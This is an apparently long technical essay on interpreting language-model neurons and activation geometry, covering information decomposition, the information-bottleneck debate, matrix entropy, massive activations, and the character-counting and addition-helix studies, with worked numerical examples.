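|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

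M is the exclusive or (XOR) of A and B. Half the sentences contain an error when A is on, and half do when A is off, so A carries 0 bits about M. The same is true of B. But A and B together determine M, so I(A, B; M) is 1 bit. The conditional information I(A; M | B) is also 1 bit.

An analyst who scores neurons one at a time would discard both A and B. A linear classifier would do little better, getting at most three of the four rows right. Testing every pair would find A and B, but the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B form about 29 billion pairs, and the search would still miss a label that depends on three neurons in the same way. In a less balanced sample, each neuron usually carries some information by itself, so its score is rarely exactly zero, but it can still be far too low.

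### Redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition describes how two neurons share information about a label. Williams and Beer proposed it in 2010, according to *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). It divides the total into redundancy, which either neuron provides, unique information, which only one of them provides, and synergy, which requires both:

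I(A, B; M) = redundancy + unique(A) + unique(B) + synergy

I(A; M) = redundancy + unique(A)

I(B; M) = redundancy + unique(B)

In the XOR example, the whole bit is synergy. If A and B were instead both on for every French text and both off for every English one, the whole bit about the language would be redundancy.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the data alone don't determine the parts. Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy. Separating them requires a definition of one of the parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; M) and I(B; M). They note that this choice is standard for Gaussian variables but may not suit others, for which it gives an upper bound on redundancy.

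Suppose the label records both a text's language and whether it is formal, with four equally likely values. One neuron carries the language and the other the formality. The neurons share no information, and each can be read without the other, yet the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Because the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, any overestimate of redundancy inflates synergy by the same amount.

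Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but no definition can have all the properties they want, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that none is best for every purpose. The number of parts also grows so quickly with the number of neurons that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more. Most studies therefore decompose pairs or triplets and average the results.

### Information flow about a message

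Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, used the XOR case to work out what "information flow" should mean. They model a system as nodes that send values to each other in successive steps, and ask where information about a chosen variable, the message M, travels. Their basic requirement is that if no connection carries information about M at one step, none can carry it later.

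A definition of flow that checks only whether each connection's value alone depends on M can miss information carried jointly by several connections. For example, let Z be a coin flip independent of M. One node sends M XOR Z, another sends Z, and a third combines the two values to recover M. Each value alone carries 0 bits about M, so under this definition the flow would vanish and then reappear.

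Conditioning on one other connection solves that case but fails when the sender mixes M with two coin flips. Conditioning on all the other connections fails when every value is sent twice, because neither copy adds anything to the other. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that a connection with value X carries flow about M if

I(M; X | S) > 0 for at least one set S of other connections at the same step

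The set S may be empty. They prove that this definition meets their requirement and that a path of such connections leads from the input to any node whose output depends on M.

Under this definition, the connection that sends Z carries flow about M, even though Z was not computed from M. A measure based only on observation can't exclude Z without also excluding M XOR Z, because both have the same statistical relationship to M. Intervening on M distinguishes them, because changing M changes M XOR Z but not Z. Flow is also not conserved, since it can start at a node that received none, and a node can send out several copies of what it received.

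Testing for flow directly is infeasible in a transformer layer with 4,096 coordinates, because each coordinate can be combined with 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ subsets of the others. Under the definition, however, a neuron that carries 0 bits about a label by itself may still be part of the route that information about the label takes. Experiments must determine whether flow also predicts causal effects. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) compared the flow on each connection of small networks with the effect of pruning it. Pruning the parts with a high ratio of bias-related to accuracy-related flow gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than pruning at random.

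### Why information about the input doesn't change

Many studies measure the information between the input and a whole layer, but this number is useless in an ordinary network. A model computes the same vector every time it is given the same prompt, and different prompts nearly always give different vectors, so the vector identifies the prompt. With 4,096 equally likely prompts, the information is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits at any layer where their vectors all differ, whether the model is trained or random.

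*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) gives the general result for networks whose nonlinearity is strictly increasing. If the inputs come from a finite set, the information is constant for almost all choices of weights. It is infinite if the inputs are continuous, because a continuous activation can store detail in arbitrarily small differences.

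If every prompt has its own activation vector in a layer and its own fixed label, the layer carries all the information about the label. Later layers may not be able to use that information, since recovering it might require a lookup table with one entry per prompt.

Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible transformation. Stretching, bending or scrambling an activation cloud doesn't change the number of bits, as long as no two points merge. Exact mutual information therefore can't measure the cloud's shape.

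To get a number that varies, researchers blur the activations. Binning treats inputs in the same bin as identical. Take four equally likely inputs that give one neuron activations of 0.112, 0.126, 0.48 and 0.93, with bins starting at zero:

| Bin width | Inputs in each occupied bin | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| 0.1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 3, 1 | 0.81 bits |

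The alternative is to add random noise, which makes two inputs hard to distinguish if their activations differ by less than the width of the noise. With either method, the estimate depends on the bin width or noise level. It also depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation while keeping the bins fixed tends to raise the estimate.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

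This dependence was central to a dispute about how networks learn. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks with at most 12 neurons per layer to assign a yes-or-no label to 4,096 input patterns. They used tanh neurons, which keep activations between −1 and 1, and divided that range into 30 bins. The measured information about the input rose early in training and then fell slowly for most of the rest of it.

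They interpreted the fall as compression, in which the network discards details irrelevant to the label. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and believed compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. They also argued that interpreting single neurons is practically meaningless, because many different networks perform equally well. But that argument is about comparing networks, and a neuron can still have a definite role in one trained network, as patching experiments show.

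In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression result with the original code and then changed the nonlinearity. Networks with ReLU showed no compression. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, gave about as much compression as training on random batches. Some networks generalised well without compressing.

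Saxe and colleagues explained the difference between tanh and ReLU neurons with a single neuron. When a tanh neuron's input weight is small, its activations lie near zero and occupy few bins. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, so the measured information rises. A very large weight pushes almost all of them to −1 or 1, so they fall mostly into two bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading as the weight grows. They also pointed out that the bins are not part of the network, so it is unclear why losing information in this sense should help the network generalise.

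### Measured compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. This made the mutual information between the input and each layer finite and allowed it to change as the network trained. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. A network that classified handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1 and 2,200 with β = 0.5.

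Their smallest example is one tanh neuron with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Only the input 3 belongs to the second class. The weight starts at zero, so all four activations are equal and the neuron carries 0 bits. As the weight grows, the activations separate, and if all four are distinguishable, the neuron carries 2 bits. The information then falls to 1.5 bits when −3 and −1 merge near the lower limit of tanh, and to 0.81 bits when 1 merges with them. This merging of inputs with the same label is the measured compression.

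With more noise, the three inputs of the first class overlap from the start. The information then only rises, as the two classes move apart. The same training can therefore appear to compress information at one noise level and increase it at another.

They found the same link in the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had studied. In its fifth layer, which has three neurons, information rose until epoch 28, when the points started to move apart along a curve. Around epoch 80 the points began to cluster, and the information fell. When they added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, tight clusters no longer formed and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it.

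Clustering can also occur without saturation. A linear network lost measured information too, because its layers projected the points into fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. This qualifies the conclusion of Saxe and colleagues, whose linear networks did not compress.

The comparison also counts against the idea that compression prevents overfitting. In the network without the penalty, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were compressing. The network with the penalty showed neither compression nor a similar rise in test loss. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded only that compression and generalisation may not be causally related, and two training set-ups can't support a much stronger claim.

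For ordinary networks without noise, they showed that the binned estimate equals the entropy of the bins. This entropy is high when the points occupy many bins and low when they crowd into a few. The earlier studies had therefore measured real clustering but mislabeled it.

### Too many dimensions and too few samples

Neither kind of blur works well for large layers. Goldfeld and colleagues proved an error bound for their noise-based estimator that grows exponentially with the number of neurons and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. For their small network, guaranteeing an error within 10% of the plotted range would have taken 4 billion samples under this bound. They used 4 million after finding that more made no difference. A language model's layer has thousands of dimensions, compared with a dozen in their network.

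Binning fails in a different way, by creating too many cells. Even with two bins per neuron, a layer with 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ cells. In the digit classifier, nearly every one of 10,000 images fell in its own cell, at every layer and throughout training, so the estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits and couldn't reveal any clustering. The binned entropy of single neurons in the third layer did gradually decline.

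Distances between points were still informative. Goldfeld and colleagues compared the distances between images of the same digit with those between images of different digits. The two distributions overlapped heavily in the two convolutional layers but separated after one epoch in the later, fully connected layers. For a language model, I think comparing distances is a better starting point than estimating information in bits, because it needs no bins and shows whether a cluster corresponds to a label.

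The blur also closely resembles the distance scale ε in persistent homology, which determines which points count as connected. At a scale of 1, the six points 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 form two groups of three, so knowing the group gives 1 bit about the input. Six evenly spaced points over the same range are 1.04 apart and remain separate at that scale, which gives 2.58 bits. The two sets have the same average 0-bar but different blurred information.

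Goldfeld and colleagues use "compression" to mean that points draw together. The "topological compression" that Fay and colleagues describe is closer to the opposite, since injected prompts are spaced more widely. At a fixed noise level, this wider spacing would tend to raise the measured information.

### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy avoids both bins and added noise. Skean and colleagues (2025) applied it across the layers of language models. The analyst takes the dot product of every pair of rows in the data matrix, arranges the results in a square table and computes its eigenvalues. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy is

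S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.92 bits, and three equal eigenvalues give 1.58 bits. If the mean vector has been subtracted from every row, each eigenvalue's share of the total, pᵢ, is the same as for the covariance matrix. Another version of the entropy formula, −log₂ Σ pᵢ², then equals the base-2 logarithm of the participation ratio.

Matrix-based entropy is expressed in bits, but it measures how evenly a layer's activation vectors spread over their directions, not how much information they carry about the input. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 can reduce the entropy almost to zero, yet no information is lost, because dividing that coordinate by 100 recovers every vector. A low value in the middle layers can likewise come from a few very large activations.

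### Synergy between attention heads

Studies of synergy in language models have so far looked mainly at components larger than neurons. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models generate 100-token responses to prompts from six categories of task. At each token they recorded the length of every attention head's output vector. For each pair of heads, they then estimated the redundancy and synergy that persist over time. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they used experts instead of heads.

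One study ranked each attention head by its average synergy and by its average redundancy, and took the difference between the two ranks. Middle layers were the most synergistic in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

They also removed heads from the models, and removing them in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random or redundant heads. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning while updating only half of its heads. Updating the synergistic half gave accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations higher than updating a random half, and about 5.0 standard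 deviations higher than updating the redundant half. Supervised fine-tuning showed no significant difference. Each condition had five runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The interventions show that the selected heads matter, but they don't show that synergy is the reason. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while randomly selected heads are spread over the whole model. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth.

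The measurement has limits too. The length of a vector leaves out its direction. If a head writes (3, 0) for French and (0, 3) for English, its output has length 3 either way, so the length carries 0 bits about the language, while the full vector carries 1. As Riedl and Rosas note, the study used the minimum rule for redundancy and covered only pairs of heads, so it can't detect information that requires three or more. The synergy concerns how the heads' activity develops over time, which may be unrelated to any particular label or message.

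### Why a count of active neurons is not information

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, counted active neurons, those with an output above zero, in six models. They compared ordinary prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering. In LLaMA3.1-70B, on the AQuA set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, an average of about 820,000 neurons were active per token with ordinary prompts and about 790,000 with chain-of-thought prompts.

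The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, and their direction depended on the task. In the final layers, chain-of-thought prompts reduced the count for tasks with open-ended answers, such as the word problems in GSM8K. They increased it for tasks with a fixed set of answers, including AQuA, even though the total for AQuA fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought acts as a "pruner" in open-ended tasks and an "amplifier" in the others, but caution that their evidence doesn't establish causes.

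The number of active neurons doesn't determine how much information they carry. Suppose exactly two of four neurons are active on every input. If the same two are always active, the on-off states of the four neurons carry 0 bits. If each input activates one of the six possible pairs, and all pairs are equally common, the states carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

The threshold at zero is also a problem in gated models such as LLaMA, because a neuron with a negative activation counts as inactive but may have a large effect. If the count uses the full activation, flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out for a neuron would change the count but not the model's output. Yang and colleagues' formula contains only one reading matrix, so it is unclear whether they applied the threshold to the gate or to the full activation.

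The two kinds of prompt also make the model write different text. An average over a worked solution includes many tokens that a short answer lacks, and different tokens activate different numbers of neurons. Running the model on the same text after both kinds of prompt would show how much of the 30,000-neuron difference remains.

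## How neuron activity produces the shape of a cloud

Two inputs can activate the same number of neurons and still lie far apart in an activation cloud, because the distance between them depends on how much each activation differs. Each column of the data matrix adds its squared difference to the squared distance. Averaged over all pairs of inputs, a column's contribution is twice its variance. If three columns have variances of 6, 3 and 1, the mean squared distance is 20, and the first column contributes 60% of it. An analyst can use this to check whether a few columns account for a geometric result, or to explain a curve in the cloud by the neurons whose activity changes along it.

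### From activations to distances in the residual stream

MLP neurons change distances in the residual stream through their output vectors, so the directions of those vectors matter too. Let the matrix W have the output vectors as its columns. If a and b are the MLP activations for two inputs, the block's updates differ by W(a − b), and the squared distance between the updates is

(a − b)ᵀWᵀW(a − b)

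Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of the output vectors of neurons i and j. Suppose two neurons are each more active by 1 on the first input, and no other neuron differs. If both output vectors have length 1, the result depends on the angle between them:

| Angle between output vectors | Squared distance between activations | Squared distance between updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 4 |
| 60° | 2 | 3 |
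| 90° | 2 | 2 |
| 180° | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, both neurons respond to the difference between the inputs, but their outputs cancel, so the updates are identical. Since the MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular. The cloud of MLP activations can therefore have a different shape from the cloud of updates.

Differences between the updates also add to differences already in the stream. If two inputs differ by (3, 0) before the block and their updates differ by (−2, 0), the inputs end up 1 apart. Depletion neurons, which write against the direction they read, can pull inputs together in this way.

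Each source's share of a squared distance is the dot product of its contribution with the total difference. Here the total difference is (1, 0), so the incoming difference has a share of 3 and the update a share of −2, which add up to the squared distance of 1. Removing a source can change the squared distance by an amount other than its share. Without the update, the squared distance would rise to 9, an increase of 8 rather than 2.

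### Different responses with the same geometry

Neuroscientists describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which gives its average response to each value of some property, such as the orientation of an edge. *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, a review by Kriegeskorte and Wei, explains how the width of these curves shapes the cloud. If each neuron responds to a wide range of orientations, the cloud is close to a circle, and the responses to orientations 30 degrees apart are much closer together than the responses to orientations 90 degrees apart. If each neuron responds to a narrow range, the two orientations in each pair may activate entirely different neurons, so their responses are equally far apart in both pairs. The cloud then spreads over many more dimensions.

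Different responses can give the same distances, as with the rotated points A, B and C. They can even differ in how selective the neurons are. The table shows four inputs and two possible sets of four neurons:

| Input | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Q | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| R | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| S | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

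Every pair of inputs is √2 apart in both sets. In the first, each neuron responds to only one input. In the second, one neuron is always on and each of the others responds to two inputs. An analyst who has only the distances can't tell whether selective neurons produced them.

Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the distances are still enough to determine how well a decoder could tell the inputs apart, if the noise is independent of the input and equal in every direction. They also describe each tuning curve as a projection of the cloud onto one axis. The response pattern of a neuron that reads from a curved cloud can therefore come from the cloud's curvature, as happens when language models add numbers.

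### Coordinates that dominate the measurement

Suppose a cloud has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 100 and 99 with a variance of 1. The participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over directions, is

(100 + 99)² / (100² + 99) ≈ 3.9

Without the first coordinate, the measured dimension is 99. A paper could report that the full cloud has about four dimensions, although 99 of its coordinates vary independently and equally.

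Early studies of this problem used cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Researchers had found that random pairs of word vectors in BERT and GPT-2 were surprisingly similar, as if the whole cloud lay in a narrow cone. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel split the similarity into one term per coordinate:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|)

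"All Bark and No Bite" found that a few "rogue dimensions" contributed most of the cosine similarity between activations. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but it drops to zero if the first coordinate is removed. Their Euclidean distance is √2 with or without that coordinate, because it is the same in both vectors and cancels in the subtraction. Large coordinates can therefore distort cosine similarity even when they have no effect on Euclidean distance.

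Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardise the coordinates, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026). This improves the measurement, but the model may still depend on the large coordinates. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work on BERT in which zeroing the outlier weights after fine-tuning significantly lowered task performance.

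*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked these coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to how often each token occurs in the training text, and attributed them to uneven word frequencies rather than to the transformer architecture. However, Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-style models on ordinary text and avoided high kurtosis by changing the optimiser, the RMSNorm gains and the softmax. If uneven word frequencies also cause these coordinates in GPT-style models, they can't be a sufficient cause.

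### Massive activations and low entropy

In larger language models, a few coordinates can become far more extreme at particular tokens. Sun and colleagues, who named these values "massive activations" in 2024, found them mainly at delimiters and at the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. Some were at least a thousand times as large as the typical activation.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the drop in matrix-based entropy in the middle layers of many models to massive activations. Earlier work had suggested that the model was discarding irrelevant information. The paper measures the entropy of a matrix with one row for each token in a prompt, so a single row with a very large norm can determine the result.

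Their proof is short. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows' projections onto the best-fitting direction. The direction of the first token is one candidate, so the eigenvalue is at least

M + αR

where M is the first token's squared length, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first.

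Suppose the first token has length 1,000, and 99 others have length 10 and are perpendicular to it and to each other. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so one direction holds 99% of the total. The entropy is 0.14 bits with the first token and 6.63 bits without it, which is the maximum for 99 tokens. The full matrix therefore has low entropy even though the other tokens are as spread out as they can be.

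In six models run on about 7,500 mathematics problems, entropy fell at the same layers where the first token's vector became very long. The layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9. Attention sinks appeared at about the same point. These are heads that put much of their attention on a token with little meaning, which lets them add almost nothing to the stream. The layer where these changes happened was fixed for each model, as expected, because the first token can attend only to itself and so has the same vectors in every prompt.

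One experiment tested the cause by removing the MLP block's contribution to the first token at the layers where the massive activations emerge. In LLaMA3 8B, removing it at the first layer alone kept the normalised entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of 0.02, and the share of heads acting as sinks fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, it had to be removed at several layers. In some models, sinks remained even after the entropy had recovered, so the experiment is stronger evidence about what causes the low entropy than about what causes the sinks.

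Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information between tokens in the early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. They note that simple classifiers work best on middle-layer activations, while next-token prediction improves up to the last layer. But the drop in the activations' entropy isn't good evidence of compression, since the length of the first token's activation vector can cause it alone. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would test whether that token causes the drop.

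*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction. This is hard to reconcile with the several stages found in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, unless the papers define emergence differently.

The problem mainly affects clouds made of all the tokens in one prompt, like those of Jiang and colleagues. Fay and colleagues used only the last token of each prompt, so their clouds don't include the first token. A few coordinates could still dominate those clouds.

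### Decomposing a geometric result

A difference between two clouds can be decomposed in the same way as a single distance. Suppose the mean squared distance is 400 for ordinary prompts and 460 for injected ones. If the variance of coordinate 17 rises from 20 to 50, its contribution rises from 40 to 100 and explains the whole increase. An analyst can check for this in five steps:

1. Compute each coordinate's variance in both clouds and rank the coordinates by how much they contribute to the difference. Also check whether a few rows lie unusually far from the mean.
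2. On new prompts, remove the top coordinates from the saved vectors and repeat the original measurement.
3. Remove the same number of random coordinates as a control.
4. Restore all the coordinates, standardise them and repeat the measurement.
5. Find out which inputs give the top coordinates unusual values.

Both clouds must be standardised with the same means and standard deviations. If each cloud is standardised with its own, every coordinate has a variance of 1 in both, which removes any difference in average spacing. Standardising also magnifies coordinates that barely vary, so a result that appears only after standardising may come from tiny fluctuations in those coordinates.

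A coordinate's variance is only a rough guide to its effect on barcodes and TwoNN. Nearest neighbours tend to have similar values on a high-variance coordinate, so it may contribute much less to the distance between them than to the distance between random inputs. Decomposing the edges of the minimum spanning tree is a better way to explain longer 0-bars, because the edge lengths are the bar lengths.

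The procedure can also miss a dominant direction that doesn't lie along an axis. If the cloud with 100 coordinates were rotated so that every coordinate had a variance of 1.99, the participation ratio would still be 3.9, but removing any one coordinate would hardly change it. Removing the first principal direction raises the ratio to 99 with or without the rotation. If removing a principal direction changes the participation ratio but removing single coordinates doesn't, the low ratio comes from a combination of coordinates.

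### How a model counts characters

Many units can also produce a cloud's shape together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how many it can hold and whether the next word will fit, all from a sequence of tokens that doesn't include character counts.

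The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They made little progress at first with probing and patching because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features across several layers. Ten of its features responded to the number of characters since the last line break. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

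Next, they averaged the layer-2 residual vectors of all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 points. The points formed a twisting curve, and six principal directions accounted for 95% of their variance. The ten features alone closely reproduced the curve.

Overlapping features produce a curve because one feature's activation falls while the next one's rises. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions have activations of (1, 0) at 45 characters, (0.7, 0.7) at 50 and (0, 1) at 55. The path through these points bends, since its two steps have a total length of 1.52 (0.76 each), while the straight-line distance from 45 to 55 is only 1.41.

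To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the directions the curve occupies. Prediction errors rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six main directions was enough to control whether the model predicted a line break.

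### What the curve and the units each explained

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model represents counts on a curve instead of a straight line. On a line, 150 counts would be either too close together to distinguish or spread over a huge range of vector lengths, and normalisation would remove much of that range. A line also makes it hard to compare two counts, because the product of two numbers keeps growing as either one increases, instead of peaking where they match.

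On a unit circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the points coincide. Rotating one set of points moves that peak. Some attention heads do this on the more complicated counting curve, rotating the current count so that it aligns with a slightly larger line width. They therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

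One such head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. The researchers predicted from the geometry that there would be others, and they found several heads with different offsets. Together, these heads separate values that produce similar outputs in a single head.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary based on three principal directions predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

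To learn how the model computes the count, which the curve alone doesn't show, the researchers studied individual attention heads. Five heads in the first layer each wrote almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs was curved and predicted the count with an R² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raised the R² to 0.97.

Studying the heads also exposed a weakness that the average curve would not have suggested. Some of the heads attend to "@@" in code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for counting. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose distracted these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, so inserting something odd doesn't by itself explain the disruption.

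Averaging also hides some differences between features, because each point on the curve averages over all line widths. Three features responded to the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded more strongly on long lines and another on tokens close to the end of a line. The study used attention heads and learned features, so it doesn't show whether single MLP neurons divide up the curve the same way.

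A reproduction, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), found similar curves in open models. It used 1,000 documents and trained linear probes to predict the count. The best R² was 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.36 in GPT-2. The count was most readable between layers 3 and 18, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This evidence is weaker because it doesn't include interventions and because the line width was always 150 characters, so the curves could represent either the number of characters used or the number remaining. Concentrated variance is also a poor measure of how clear a curve is. In Gemma-3-4B, three principal directions held 98% of the variance between the averages, the highest share of any model, but the probe's R² was only 0.49.

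### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced a curved representation down to MLP neurons. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the residual vector of a number a as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where its position repeats every T steps. With T = 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point. The linear term a stretches the circles into a helix, bringing the total to nine terms.

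To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's vector with one for the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer, and compared the helix with other fits at the best layer for each:

| Replacement | Increase in the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| actual vector | 8.34 |
| helix | 7.21 |
| circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
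| nine principal components | 6.13 |
| polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect and did better than the first nine principal components, even though those capture the most variance of any nine directions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not recover most of the effect. Removing the helix's directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

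Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds numbers by combining rotations, a method earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 3 is at 108 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 288 degrees, the position of 8. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mostly convert it into an answer.

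### The neurons that read the helix

Attribution patching identified 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages, the model still correctly answered 80% of the prompts that the intact model could answer.

The neurons' inputs rose and fell regularly as the numbers changed, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. This follows from the helix, because a neuron's input is a dot product, and the dot product of a fixed vector with points on a circle is a cosine wave. So the researchers fitted each neuron's input with waves in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance.

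Unlike a list of neurons, the helix explains why thousands of neurons share a few periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues that describes arithmetic neurons as implementing separate heuristics rather than one algorithm. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron that seems to detect one last digit could be getting its input from a shared circle. Suppose its input from the T = 10 circle peaks at 1 for answers ending in 7 and is 0.81 for answers ending in 6 or 8. Subtracting 0.85 and applying a ReLU leaves the neuron active only for answers ending in 7.

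This might also explain the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, but neither study tested it. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama than in GPT-J, possibly because Llama's gated neurons allow other methods of addition.

The geometry also fits GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by 10 and 28% were too high by 10. Numbers 10 apart coincide on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and are only 36 degrees apart on the circle with a period of 100. The researchers checked whether the model was failing to carry a digit, but errors of −10 were not significantly more common when carrying was required. They concluded that the model more likely went wrong when converting the helix into an answer.

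The neuron analysis showed which layers build the sum and which convert it, but not how the layers that build it combine two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate that computation. The helix is also an incomplete description of how GPT-J represents numbers. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix recovered less of the effect than nine principal components did.

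Both curves were easier to find because the researchers knew which variable to average over and its values had a natural order. A label with two values, such as "ordinary" and "injected", gives only two average points, which can't form a curve. To apply the method to injected prompts, an analyst would need a graded variable, such as the length of the hidden instruction or its position in the document.

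## Interpreting disagreement between neurons and geometry

Even without a graded variable to follow, an analyst can compare two conditions, such as ordinary and injected prompts, by measuring the shape of each cloud and the effect of some neurons on the output. The two results may not match, and there are four possible outcomes:

| Cloud shape | Neuron effects | What this supports | What else could produce it | Next test |
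|---|---|---|---|---|
| differs | differ | The condition changes both, perhaps through the same neurons | A confound, such as prompt length, that changes both | Give the neurons their values from the other condition and remeasure the cloud |
| differs | alike | The cloud changed in a way that doesn't alter what these neurons do to the output | A change of scale, one dominant coordinate, or too few neurons tested | Edit the activations to undo the change in shape, and measure the output |
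| alike | differ | The model uses a similar arrangement of inputs differently | A shape measure that misses the relevant difference, or interventions of unequal strength | Compare the distances between matched inputs, then patch along the directions that differ |
| alike | alike | Neither method found a difference | Too few prompts, or the wrong layer or token | Run both methods on two conditions with a known difference |

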